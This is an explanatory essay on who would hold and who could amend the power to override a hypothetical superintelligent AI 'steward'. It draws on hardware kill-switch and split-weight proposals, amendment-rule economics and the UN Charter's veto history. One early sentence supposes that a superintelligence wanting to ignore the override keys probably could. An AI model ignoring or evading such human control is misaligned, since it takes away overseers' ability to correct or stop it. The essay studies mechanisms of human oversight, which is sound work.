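# Changing Who Holds the Keys: How the First Allocation of Power to Override a Superintelligent AI Could Be Amended

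## What are override keys, and who would hold them first?

A steward is a superintelligent AI that people have entrusted with running or safeguarding much of civilization's affairs. None exists, but researchers who think someone may build one have begun to ask which people should be able to stop it and who should pick those people.

An override is a decision by authorized people that corrects, pauses, retrains or dissolves the steward. A key is a share in the power to make that decision. It can be a legal vote, like a vote on a board, a cryptographic secret, like a password that a machine needs in order to run, or both. A seat is the lasting entitlement to a key, and a key holder is the state, body or person that occupies the seat at a given time. Separating the two is useful because people die and governments fall. The allocation is the full list of seats, the weight of each, and the threshold,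 which is the number of keys needed for a decision to take effect.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes such an arrangement fairly exactly. An AI that substantially outperforms any human institution fills a defined role with a limited mandate, such as checking compliance with treaties. National and local governments keep every power they have not delegated. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, and they must reauthorize it periodically. Rost adds that identifiable human institutions must hold the override, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. The description assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate. If it does not, who holds the keys does not matter, because a superintelligence that wanted to ignore the keys probably could.

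Governments have not settled who may stop AI systems, even those of 2026. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The last restrictions on Fable 5 ended on July 1. The government had used an export control, a tool for regulating trade, because it had no tool designed for halting AI. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) concludes from this and other cases that US law has not allocated the power to halt AI. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions who should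 control an "Off Switch" and what the chain of command would look like.

### Keys in hardware, and three powers over them

Some proposals use literal keys. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI hardware carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign off once a week. The signatures would cover every device or none, so the signers could not switch off one country's machines and spare another's. Any one of the three could halt the world's large AI clusters by not signing.

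Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a related scheme in more detail. Major states act as "approvers", and AI chips accept new operating rules only when the approvers have signed them. If all must sign, each approver is a veto holder, meaning its refusal alone blocks a decision, and the approver most relaxed about risk in effect sets the rules for everyone. Alternatively, a change could require only *k* out of *n* votes. A state can then block a change by itself only if it has at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which is 34 when there are 100 votes and the threshold is 67. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a blocking share, since without one the others could together pass a rule that, for instance, throttles the chips one country mostly uses.

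This scheme involves three powers that the word "key" tends to blur. A state uses its key when it signs new rules or declines to. It chooses who holds the key when it decides which minister or agency will keep the signing device. Adding a state to the list of approvers, or removing one, changes the rule for choosing. A parliament has the same layers, since members vote on bills, citizens elect the members, and an electoral law determines who can vote and how many members each district gets.

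The amendment rule is the procedure for changing the allocation itself. Over a century it may matter the most of these powers, since whoever controls it can eventually redistribute the keys. It looks like the least important in ordinary times because years pass without anyone using it.

There are three reasons to expect that someone will want to.

Suppose two states with equal populations each start with ten votes. If one population doubles over sixty years, the other halves, and the votes stay fixed, a citizen of the smaller state will have four times the say of a citizen of the larger one.

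States can merge, split or vanish. Czechoslovakia split into the Czech Republic and Slovakia on January 1, 1993. If it had held a key, both countries would have had a plausible claim to it.

Values change, including views on who should have a say. If British voters had approved an allocation in 1900, no women would have been among them, yet by 1928 women could vote on the same terms as men. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a harder version of this problem. It argues that most beings with moral status are future beings, animals or digital minds, and that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent them. If later generations come to agree, they will inherit an allocation that gives no seat to the beings they believe it wronged.

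### The draft treaty of January 2026

Published proposals for a first allocation tend to name few key holders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, so there would be no steward to override. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, which must agree on every proactive decision. The council can admit others, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent.

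Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the most concrete proposal for a body that would build such an AI and then govern it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill expects the project to go on to develop superintelligence.

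The draft is about a development project, and it relates to a steward through the project's board. According to Forethought, the most obvious arrangement gives that board ultimate authority over the AI, including over changes to the constitution the AI follows. If AGI then became superintelligence fast enough, the project could become a de facto world government, and a vote on its board would be an override key in the full sense.

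Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China is not among the nine because MacAskill presumes the US would not accept it as a founder. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is also left out so that China might be more willing to join later.

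Votes follow equity, that is, ownership of the project:

- The United States gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15% between them.
- States "in good standing" get 10%, half of it in equal portions per country and half by population. These are non-members that have not trained very large models without permission and have not attacked members.
- The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but only countries get votes.

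Most questions need only a simple majority, which the US has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on the principles it must follow, when to deploy it, and who counts as being in good standing. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the US makes the day-to-day ones.

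In MacAskill's summary, the plan also gives the founding states physical means of control, which are allocated differently from the votes. Half the project's data centers would be in the US and half in other founding states, and every founding state's leader would have access to kill switches in all of them. If "access" means that a leader can act alone, any one of the nine leaders could stop the AI.

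The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founder a piece of the decryption key. Decrypting the weights to run a copy would require two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders, whoever sets up the system would pick a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and so reveal the key. Five points leave every possible key equally likely, so five founders acting together would learn nothing about it.

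The US would have more than half the votes but only one of the nine pieces of the decryption key. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights over American objections, and any four founders could block decryption. MacAskill intends this to guard against the US seizing the data centers once AGI exists, though he concedes that the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. In the same footnotes, he describes a milder version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

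The treaty text in the appendix includes none of this hardware, neither kill switches nor split weights, and it gives the US a majority of the votes.

### Who could amend it?

The treaty text classes amendments as major decisions, so they need two-thirds of the vote share. Everyone other than the US holds at most 48% of the equity. No amendment can therefore pass without American votes, including one that would reduce the American share.

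It is harder to say how much help the US would need. If all 100 percentage points carry votes, the US would need another 14.7. The other eight founders have 15 in total, but the draft does not specify how they divide it. With an equal split, each would have just under 1.9, so the US would need all eight, or some votes from outside the founding group.

Sales to companies could let the US amend the treaty alone, because equity that a company buys carries no vote. Suppose companies buy the whole 23%, and the project recalculates each state's share from the equity that does carry votes. The US then holds 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, which is more than the two-thirds it needs. It would reach exactly two-thirds once companies had bought 22 points, leaving 78 that carry votes.

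It is also unclear whether the 10% of equity for states in good standing carries votes. The text ties votes to equity, which these states have, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and they are not members. If they do not vote, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to bring the US to two-thirds of the votes.

| Who buys the 23% | Do states in good standing vote? | Points that carry votes | US share of votes | Can the US amend alone? |
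|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| States | No | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The US might not need a corporate buyer. The 23% goes on sale in stages, so nobody owns it on the first day. If unsold equity isn't counted, the US starts with 52 out of 77 and could rewrite the treaty before any outside state buys in.

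All of this depends on how one reads the draft, which does not mention recalculation. The two-thirds threshold may apply to all equity, voting or not, in which case company purchases make amendment harder. With 23% in corporate hands, the US would need 14.7 of the 25 percentage points left to other states, or nearly three-fifths. How the threshold is counted therefore determines whether a single government can change the allocation alone or needs substantial support from other states.

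In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders, which is six out of nine. If that rule applied to amendments, the US could never amend the treaty alone, whatever its share of the votes, and any four founders could block an amendment. But the treaty text does not include the requirement for founders' agreement, and the summary does not list amendments among its examples of major decisions. The treaty therefore protects the smaller founders only if it is read together with the summary.

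The draft is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network, but Intelsat's voting rules protected allies better than the draft's flat two-thirds rule does. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes those early rules. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the US began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. However, fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5% from other members, so the US would have needed allied votes for them even if its own share had grown.

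It would be unfair to hold this research note to the standard of a treaty reviewed by lawyers. Forethought labels it work in progress. MacAskill does not plan to pursue this line of research, and he expects to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". Since first writing the note, he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend.

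MacAskill also calls the list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as feasible, because the US would not accept less influence and would likely decide everything by itself otherwise. He may well be right about the 2020s, but his argument rests on the present distribution of power, and the voting weights it justifies would stay fixed as that distribution changed. He describes the arrangement as interim, with a definitive one due by 2045, but the treaty text gives no separate rule for adopting the replacement. If the ordinary amendment rule applies, the US could veto the replacement too.

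## Why do first allocations of power resist change?

The US veto over a replacement treaty in 2045 would come from a particular clause, which a different draft could leave out. Other obstacles would remain, and economists, political scientists and lawyers have described at least four general ones precisely enough to use in calculations. First, the people who would lose by a change often have to consent to it. Second, a fixed threshold can become harder to meet as more voters join. Third, even a large shift in opinion may not change the deciding votes. Fourth, voters who like a change may still reject it because they fear the change that would follow it.

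### When the losers must consent

Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the US Constitution, every state had to agree to an amendment. *Amending the Constitution* (Dixon and Holden, 2009) recounts that between 1781 and 1783, a single state's veto defeated several proposals to let Congress levy taxes. Rhode Island and New York both used their vetoes.

Requiring unanimity can make an amendment much harder to pass. Suppose nine key holders vote on an amendment, and each supports it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All nine agree with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. If six votes are enough, the amendment passes with probability 91% (the sum of 17.6%, 30.2%, 30.2% and 13.4% for exactly six, seven, eight and nine votes).

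This calculation assumes every holder is equally likely to agree, which is unrealistic for a change in the allocation. Shares of the vote add up to 100%, so one holder's share can rise only if another's falls, and a holder whose share would fall will usually refuse. The table shows the chance of success if some of the nine are certain to refuse and each of the others still agrees with probability 0.8.

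| Holders certain to refuse | All nine must agree | Six of nine must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 91% |
| 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0% | 26% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Under the six-of-nine rule, an amendment that takes votes from only one holder passes four times in five, while one that takes a few votes from each of four holders never passes. The lower threshold therefore favors amendments that concentrate the loss on few holders, whether or not those holders have too many votes.

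Some constitutions require the consent of those who would lose power from a change. Under Article V of the US Constitution, which governs amendments, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without agreeing to it. The UN Charter gives five states a veto over any change to the Charter, including changes to the veto itself.

In theory, the winners from a change could pay the losers to agree to it. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, applies the Coase theorem, which implies that if bargaining costs nothing, any change that creates more value than it destroys will pass, whatever the threshold, because the winners can compensate enough of the losers. Gilbert then assumes that bargaining is costly, which is sensible for an electorate of millions but less obviously right for nine governments, which can trade votes for money, market access or military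 protection. However, a government that sells its key also gives up the leverage it would need to collect later payments, so it would probably want most of the price in advance.

### The denominator problem

The US Constitution replaced the requirement for unanimity with supermajorities. An amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. These fractions have stayed the same since 1789, while the number of states has grown from 13 to 50.

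Suppose an amendment needs three-quarters of states to ratify it, and each state does so independently with probability 0.7. With 13 states, ten must ratify, and the amendment succeeds 42% of the time. With 50 states, it needs 38 and succeeds 22% of the time. With 193, the size of the United Nations, it needs 145 and succeeds 7% of the time. Average support is 70% in every case, slightly below the threshold, but the share of states that ratify varies less by chance when there are more states, so it reaches the threshold less often.

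Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, call this the denominator problem. In their example, each voter decides by coin toss and an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes. Six voters pass it 34% of the time, 24 voters 8%, and 100 voters less than 1%. They add that a larger body also needs more time to hear its members and more bargaining to satisfy them.

The statistical part of the argument is more fragile than these figures suggest, as the next table shows. The middle column raises each member's probability of agreeing to 0.8, which is above the threshold. The last column keeps the average probability at 0.7 but drops the assumption that members decide independently. Half the time the mood is favorable and each member agrees with probability 0.9, and half the time it is unfavorable and the probability is 0.5.

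| Members | Votes needed | Support 0.7, independent | Support 0.8, independent | Support 0.7 on average, shared mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 42% | 75% | 51% |
| 50 | 38 | 22% | 81% | 50% |
| 193 | 145 | 7% | 96% | 50% |

Adding members makes an amendment less likely to pass if average support is below the threshold, and more likely if it is above. If members respond to the same events, their number hardly matters, because the amendment passes when the general mood favors it and fails otherwise. Governments deciding whether to reallocate keys after, say, a near-disaster with the steward would be closer to the last column than the first.

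Dixon and Holden's 2009 paper addresses the broader question of which threshold a group should want. Each voter has an ideal policy somewhere on a line, and a voter's loss grows faster and faster as the actual policy moves away from that ideal. The voters choose a policy and a threshold before they learn their own ideals. Once they learn them, any coalition large enough to meet the threshold can change the policy. A low threshold exposes each voter to oppression, meaning a change that helps a majority slightly but hurts that voter badly, while a high threshold exposes voters to blocking, meaning that a few people prevent a change that would help many.

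The best threshold balances the two risks. It rises with the importance of the issue and how widely the voters' ideals differ. It falls as the number of voters grows, because each voter becomes less likely to be in an oppressed minority and more likely to suffer from blocking. In one worked example, Dixon and Holden find that three voters should require unanimity, while five voters with the same attitude to risk should require only four of the five votes.

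To apply this to the United States, they looked for a degree of risk aversion that would have made the 1789 thresholds the best choice at the time. They then kept it fixed and recalculated the best thresholds for the larger bodies of 2008.

| Body | Members in 1789 | Threshold in 1789 | Members in 2008 | Equivalent threshold in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 26 | 67% | 100 | 59% |
| House of Representatives | 65 | 67% | 435 | 53% |
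| States | 13 | 75% | 50 | 62% |

The Equal Rights Amendment, which Congress sent to the states in 1972, would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. Thirty-five states ratified it within the time limit, but it needed 38. A threshold of 62% of the states would have required only 31.

The calibrated figure for the House overstates the effect of growth, since the model's best threshold for 65 members was already 62%. The model also draws each voter's ideal independently and keeps the spread of ideals constant. By the measure Dixon and Holden use, the gap between the two main groups in the House was 0.52 in the first Congress and about 0.6 in 1984, which supports the assumption of a constant spread. But the gap had reached 0.96 by the time they wrote, and in their model that much polarization favors a higher threshold.

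Dixon and Holden's 2011 paper also provides some direct evidence. It compared 41 US states year by year and found that a lower house one standard deviation larger was associated with 0.27 fewer constitutional amendments a year, about 15% of the average. Rules that let a simple majority of legislators approve amendments at least partly offset the effect, as the theory predicts, because tossing more coins doesn't make a majority of heads less likely. States with large legislatures may differ in ways the study did not capture, but the pattern held under several statistical methods.

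One remedy is a sliding scale that lowers the required fraction as members join. Dixon and Holden estimate that the fraction should drop by roughly five percentage points for each standard deviation of growth in the legislature. This estimate assumes that each increase in the threshold deters amendments in proportion, but their data do not fit that assumption. Compared with a simple majority, a 60% rule reduced amendments by 0.60 a year, while the stricter two-thirds rule reduced them by only 0.24.

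### The core: what no permitted majority can change

Probabilities help when nobody knows how the holders will vote, but if their positions are known, one can work out exactly which allocations cannot be changed. Tsebelis does this in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* by using the core, the set of provisions that nobody can amend given the amendment rule and the voters' preferences.

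In this example, seven key holders disagree about how far votes should follow population. At position 1 every state has the same vote, and at position 7 votes are strictly proportional to population. One holder's ideal is at each position from 1 to 7, and each holder prefers allocations closer to its own ideal. The dots mark the core under each amendment rule.

| Votes needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
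|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | | | | ● | | | |
| 5 of 7 | | | ● | ● | ● | | |
| 6 of 7 | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| 7 of 7 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

If the allocation is at 3 and the rule requires five votes, holders 1, 2 and 3 oppose any move to the right, which leaves only four votes in favor. Holders 3 to 7 oppose any move to the left. The allocation therefore can't change, and neither can any other allocation from 3 to 5. An allocation at 2 is outside the core because holders 3 to 7 have the five votes to move it to the right. In general, if *q* of *n* holders must agree, the core runs from the ideal of holder *n* − *q* + 1 to the ideal of holder *q*, counting from the left.

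Now suppose opinion swings heavily toward population. Holders 1 and 2 stay where they are, the third moves from 3 to 3.5, and the other four move much further right. Tsebelis uses a shift like this to show how little may change as a result. Under the five-vote rule, the third holder's vote is still necessary, so an allocation at 3 can move to 3.5, but one at 4 cannot move right, even though four of the seven holders now want it far to the right. Under the six-vote rule, the second holder's vote is also necessary, and that holder has not changed its mind, so every allocation that was stuck before the swing is still stuck.

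The core is calculated from positions instead of probabilities, so it does not require votes to be independent. Preferences can also change, but this matters only when the holders whose votes are pivotal change their minds, and under a strict rule those are the holders most opposed to the change.

Tsebelis also proves that the core never shrinks when amendments require another body's approval, and never grows when an alternative route to amendment is added. If MacAskill's requirement for founders' agreement were applied to amendments, it could enlarge the set of frozen allocations but not shrink it. An allocation outside the core may also remain unchanged because the holders who could change it are busy with other matters or cannot agree on a replacement.

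### Voting on the voting rule

Holders also have preferences about thresholds, which depend on how they expect to vote. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) examines which voting rules would survive a vote on the rules. In its model, a group will choose between the status quo and a change, and each voter knows beforehand only the probability that he or she will want the change. A threshold of *s* votes is self-stable if no other threshold would get *s* votes to replace it.

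One of their examples adapts easily to override keys. Ten holders will decide whether to override the steward. Four trust the steward, and each has a 1% chance of wanting to override it. The other six are wary, and each has a 99% chance.

A wary holder prefers a threshold of four. If exactly three holders want the override, almost certainly all three are among the six wary ones, so any given wary holder has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them and would rather the three did not get their way. If exactly four want it, that chance rises to nearly two in three, and the wary holder would rather the four got their way. By the same reasoning, a trusting holder prefers a threshold of eight.

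Only thresholds of seven and eight votes out of ten are self-stable here. A simple majority of six is not, because the six wary holders would use it to lower the threshold to four. A threshold of four is not self-stable either, because the four trusting holders would have just enough votes to raise it again.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters whose preferred thresholds are two, two, two, three and four. If the threshold is two, the last two voters can raise it to three. If it is three, the first three voters can lower it to two. All five would change a threshold of one or five, and the first four would lower a threshold of four.

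A constitution can stop this by setting a separate rule for amendments. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every group, because at least one voter always does not want the threshold raised and at least one does not want it lowered. A two-thirds amendment rule does not guarantee stability. In a group of 16 where 11 voters usually want change, those 11 prefer a threshold of six to the majority threshold of nine, and they make up just over two-thirds of the group, enough to make the change.

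By contrast, a rule that is easier to amend than to satisfy tends not to last. School bonds in California used to need two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Californians lowered it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote.

This model needs more assumptions than the core does. Barberà and Jackson's proofs rely on independent votes, although they expect some forms of correlation to be manageable. Every voter has equal weight, which excludes a body where one state has 52% of the votes. The number of voters and their probabilities of wanting change are fixed, so a self-stable rule may stop being self-stable if the wary holders come to trust the steward. The basic model also assumes that losing a vote is equally bad in either direction. That is doubtful for an override, since failing to stop a dangerous steward could be far worse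 than pausing a safe one for a week.

### Refusing a good change for fear of the next

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, examine groups that look further ahead. In their framework, each decision also determines who makes the next one, as when a club admits members who can then vote on admitting others. They show that a group may reject a change it would like because of the changes that would follow. For example, a ruling elite might prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one but still refuse it, expecting that whoever gained power under the constitution would then introduce full democracy.

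The same thing happens in a small example where three founding states hold the keys and amend the allocation by simple majority. All three would benefit from admitting two more states, perhaps because more of the world would then accept the steward's decisions. The present arrangement is worth 5 a year to each of the two small founders, and a five-member arrangement would be worth 7.

The third founder and both newcomers have large populations. Once admitted, the newcomers would give the third founder the three votes out of five needed to allocate votes by population, and each small founder would then get only 2 a year. If that happened a year after admission, the small founders would be better off by 2 for one year and worse off by 3 every year after that. They hold two of the three original votes, so they block admission, even though all three founders wanted the change itself.

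The newcomers could promise to leave the weights alone, but nothing would hold them to it once they were part of a majority. A rule requiring four of the five votes to change the weights would work better. The two small founders could together block the second amendment, so they would accept the first. Amending or repealing that rule would also have to require four votes, or three members could repeal it and then change the weights.

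The founders resist admitting newcomers because of what they expect the newcomers to want, and independence plays no part in this. Their expectations can be wrong. Their fear may also outlast the facts that justified it, because founders who never admit anyone never find out how the newcomers would have voted.

### The case for entrenchment

The four-of-five rule is an example of entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. In this case, entrenchment makes a reform possible. Founding bargains often need something similar. A government that gives up its own AI program in return for 5% of the votes will want assurance that the other members cannot take the 5% away a year later. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a blocking share, which reflects the same concern.

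Gilbert collects other arguments for entrenchment from the legal literature. It lets people plan around existing rules, gives passions time to cool, protects minorities, and spares a society from repeatedly settling its basic framework.

Requiring unanimity for amendments also prevents endless bargaining over the allocation. Suppose three holders are dividing 100 override votes among themselves, each has one vote on amendments, and two votes are enough to pass one. They begin with 34, 33 and 33. The second and third holders can agree on 0, 50 and 50. The first can then offer the second a division of 40, 60 and 0, after which the third can offer the first 50, 0 and 50. Two of the three gain at every step, so the bargaining has no natural end. In Tsebelis's terms, there is no core, meaning no division that is safe from being replaced. Under unanimity, every division is in the core, because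 any change would take votes from a holder who could block it, so the bargaining never starts.

The outcome is worse if a holder's votes on amendments change with its override votes. After the first step, the first holder has no votes to offer anyone, and the other two have shut it out for good. An easily amended allocation can become permanent this way.

Entrenchment protects best against opinion that swings back and forth. Gilbert shows that it works much less well when opinion keeps moving in one direction. In his example, a tax rate is 1%, and three legislators would prefer 2%, 10% and 20%. A majority could raise it to 10%, but if the vote must be unanimous, the first legislator will accept only a small increase, say to 2%. Later, each legislator wants a rate one percentage point higher than before, and they agree on 3%. The unanimity rule provides neither stability, because the law keeps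 changing, nor responsiveness, because two of the three legislators remain as dissatisfied as they were.

Vote shares are a natural case for Gilbert's argument because population often moves in one direction for decades, but they may be a harder case than taxes. Gilbert's reluctant legislator comes to want a higher tax rate along with everyone else, so the rate slowly rises. A state with a shrinking population has no such reason to want fewer votes, and if its consent is necessary, its share may not change at all.

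## How has the distribution of power in the UN Charter changed since 1945?

The UN Charter, the treaty that founded the United Nations in 1945, gives five states this same veto. The organization has since grown from 51 members to 193, largely because European empires broke up. Its members have amended the Charter three times, most recently in 1973, and kept all five vetoes each time. Two of the vetoes have passed to new holders without an amendment.

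### Four articles of the Charter

In the UN General Assembly every member has one vote, but on most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations. The Security Council is much smaller, but it can impose sanctions and authorize military force, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Four articles of the Charter determine who sits on the Council, how it votes, and how members can change either.

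Article 23 gives the Security Council fifteen seats. China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States hold five permanently. The General Assembly elects ten other states for two-year terms, and a state cannot serve two terms in a row.

Article 27 requires nine votes for a Security Council decision. On non-procedural matters, these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can block a decision. If an override body worked this way, one permanent member could keep the steward running when the other fourteen members wanted to stop it.

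Article 108 sets the ordinary rule for amending the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional processes. With 193 members, each stage requires 129 states. Any permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it, even if the other 192 states do.

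Under Article 109, 129 states in the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call a general conference to review the whole Charter. The permanent members have no veto at this stage, so nine of the ten elected members could supply the Council's votes even if all five permanent members objected. Each state has one vote at the conference, and a two-thirds majority can recommend changes. But those changes need the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment, including by all five permanent members, so a conference does not make the Charter easier to change.

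### The bargain at San Francisco

Fifty states negotiated the Charter's final text at San Francisco in 1945, and many of the smaller ones objected to the veto. Justin Haner, a political scientist who favors a review, argues in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026) that these smaller states accepted the veto as a temporary arrangement, on condition that a conference would revisit it within ten years. He quotes John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, who acknowledged that the promise of a later review had been needed to get the Charter accepted.

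The written promise was weaker than that. Under the third paragraph of Article 109, if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to hold one would go on that session's agenda. The vote needed to call it would then drop to a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's then eleven members. This gave the smaller states a vote on whether to hold a conference, but the five permanent members kept their veto over anything it might propose.

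### How the Council grew from 11 seats to 15

The table shows every amendment that has taken effect, with dates from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. The Economic and Social Council, which appears twice, coordinates the UN's work on development and has no veto.

| In force | Article | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 1965 | 23 | Security Council grows from 11 members to 15 |
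| August 31, 1965 | 27 | Votes needed in the Security Council rise from 7 to 9 |
| August 31, 1965 | 61 | Economic and Social Council grows from 18 members to 27 |
| June 12, 1968 | 109 | Council votes needed to call a review conference rise from 7 to 9 |
| September 24, 1973 | 61 | Economic and Social Council grows from 27 members to 54 |

Every amendment to the UN Charter has raised the number of seats on a council or the number of votes needed for a decision. The 1968 amendment only brought Article 109 into line with the larger Security Council, and even that took two and a half years to ratify.

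Members have redistributed real power by amendment only once, when they enlarged the Security Council. In 1945, 13 of the 51 members were African or Asian. By 1965, 61 of the 114 were, but only two of the six elected seats regularly went to those regions. States had begun to split terms. In December 1964, according to a United Nations account, the Assembly gave Jordan a seat for 1965 and Mali the same seat for 1966, on the understanding that both would serve full terms if the enlargement came into force in time.

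Latin American states had proposed a Council of thirteen members, but on December 16, 1963, they agreed with the African and Asian states on fifteen, according to the minutes of the UN General Assembly's *Special Political Committee, 429th Meeting*. The Assembly approved the enlargement the next day by 97 votes to 11, with four abstentions. Only one of the five permanent members voted for it. The votes and reasons below come mainly from the record of the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), and the dates of ratification from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*.

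| Permanent member | Vote in 1963 | Reason given at the time | Ratified in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of China | For | The Council should reflect the growing importance of Africa and Asia | August 2 |
| France | Against | The Assembly should wait for a decision acceptable to all | August 24 |
| Soviet Union | Against | No amendment was lawful without the People's Republic of China | February 10 |
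| United Kingdom | Abstained | It needed time to study the larger increase | June 4 |
| United States | Abstained | It needed time to study the plan and consult the Senate | August 31 |

The Soviet Union objected because the Republic of China, which had lost the mainland in 1949 and ruled from Taiwan, still held China's seat. The Soviet delegate added that Beijing would rather redistribute the existing seats than create new ones. Albania's delegate accused him of distorting Beijing's position, and Indonesia's delegate read out a Chinese note from that September, according to which the number of seats and China's representation "need not be bundled together".

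Fourteen months later, the Soviet Union became the first of the five permanent members to ratify. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told senators that Moscow had given no explanation, but he thought the reason was its relations with African and Asian states (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *United Nations Charter Amendments*, 1965). The Soviet Union later declared that Taiwan's ratification had no legal force. It didn't contest the enlargement itself, and noted that Beijing had announced it would not object either.

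Britain had said that its abstention did not prejudge its final view, and France had supported a larger Council in principle. The American reasons are better documented. Rusk argued that if the Council stayed at eleven, African and Asian states would "move in rapidly" on the six elected seats. This was possible because the Charter did not reserve those seats for particular regions and the permanent members could not veto elections. A candidate needed two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly. African and Asian states made up 61 of the 114 members, too few to elect anyone by themselves but enough to block other candidates. Refusing the amendment would not have preserved the old distribution of seats, so the states that benefited from that distribution also had a reason to support enlargement.

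Rusk had also calculated that, with the West European and Latin American members on its side, the United States would need only one African or Asian vote to reach the required nine, and none to block a decision. Under the old rules, the United States and the same allies could reach the required seven by themselves (four permanent members, two Latin Americans and one West European). The enlargement therefore slightly weakened the United States' voting position.

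The sponsors of the amendment to add seats left the veto unchanged, and President Johnson listed this among the reasons to ratify when he asked the Senate for its consent. The sponsors probably avoided the veto because any limit on it would have needed ratification by each of the five permanent members. Cameroon's delegate had already complained that the great powers' possible veto was holding up even the extra seats.

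The elected members did gain some power collectively. Before 1965, a decision that all five permanent members supported needed only two other votes, and now it needs four. Seven of the ten elected members can also block a decision by voting together, though this shared veto is much harder to use than a permanent member's.

The Assembly left the regional division of the ten elected seats out of the Charter. The same resolution assigned five seats to Africa and Asia, two to Latin America, two to Western Europe and other states, and one to Eastern Europe. As Rusk explained in his report to Johnson, this division has only the force of an Assembly resolution. The Assembly could change it without ratification by any government. A founding treaty for override keys could likewise set the number of seats and leave their distribution to a rule that is easier to revise.

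The relief from enlargement didn't last, as the next table shows.

| Year | Members without a permanent seat | Elected seats | Members per elected seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 46 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 1965, before the amendment | 109 | 6 | 18.2 |
| 1965, after the amendment | 109 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 2026 | 188 | 10 | 18.8 |

Elected seats are now slightly scarcer, relative to the number of members, than when their scarcity led to the amendment, because the amendment set a new fixed number of seats and membership kept growing.

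### New holders under the old text

Article 23 still names "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members of the Security Council, though neither has sat on it for decades.

In October 1971 the Assembly voted by 76 to 35 to recognize the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China. It treated the matter as a dispute over which government spoke for an existing member, so the Charter did not need to be amended. The Republic of China had no veto in the Assembly, so it could not block its own removal. But this route was slow, since the People's Republic had already governed the mainland for 22 years.

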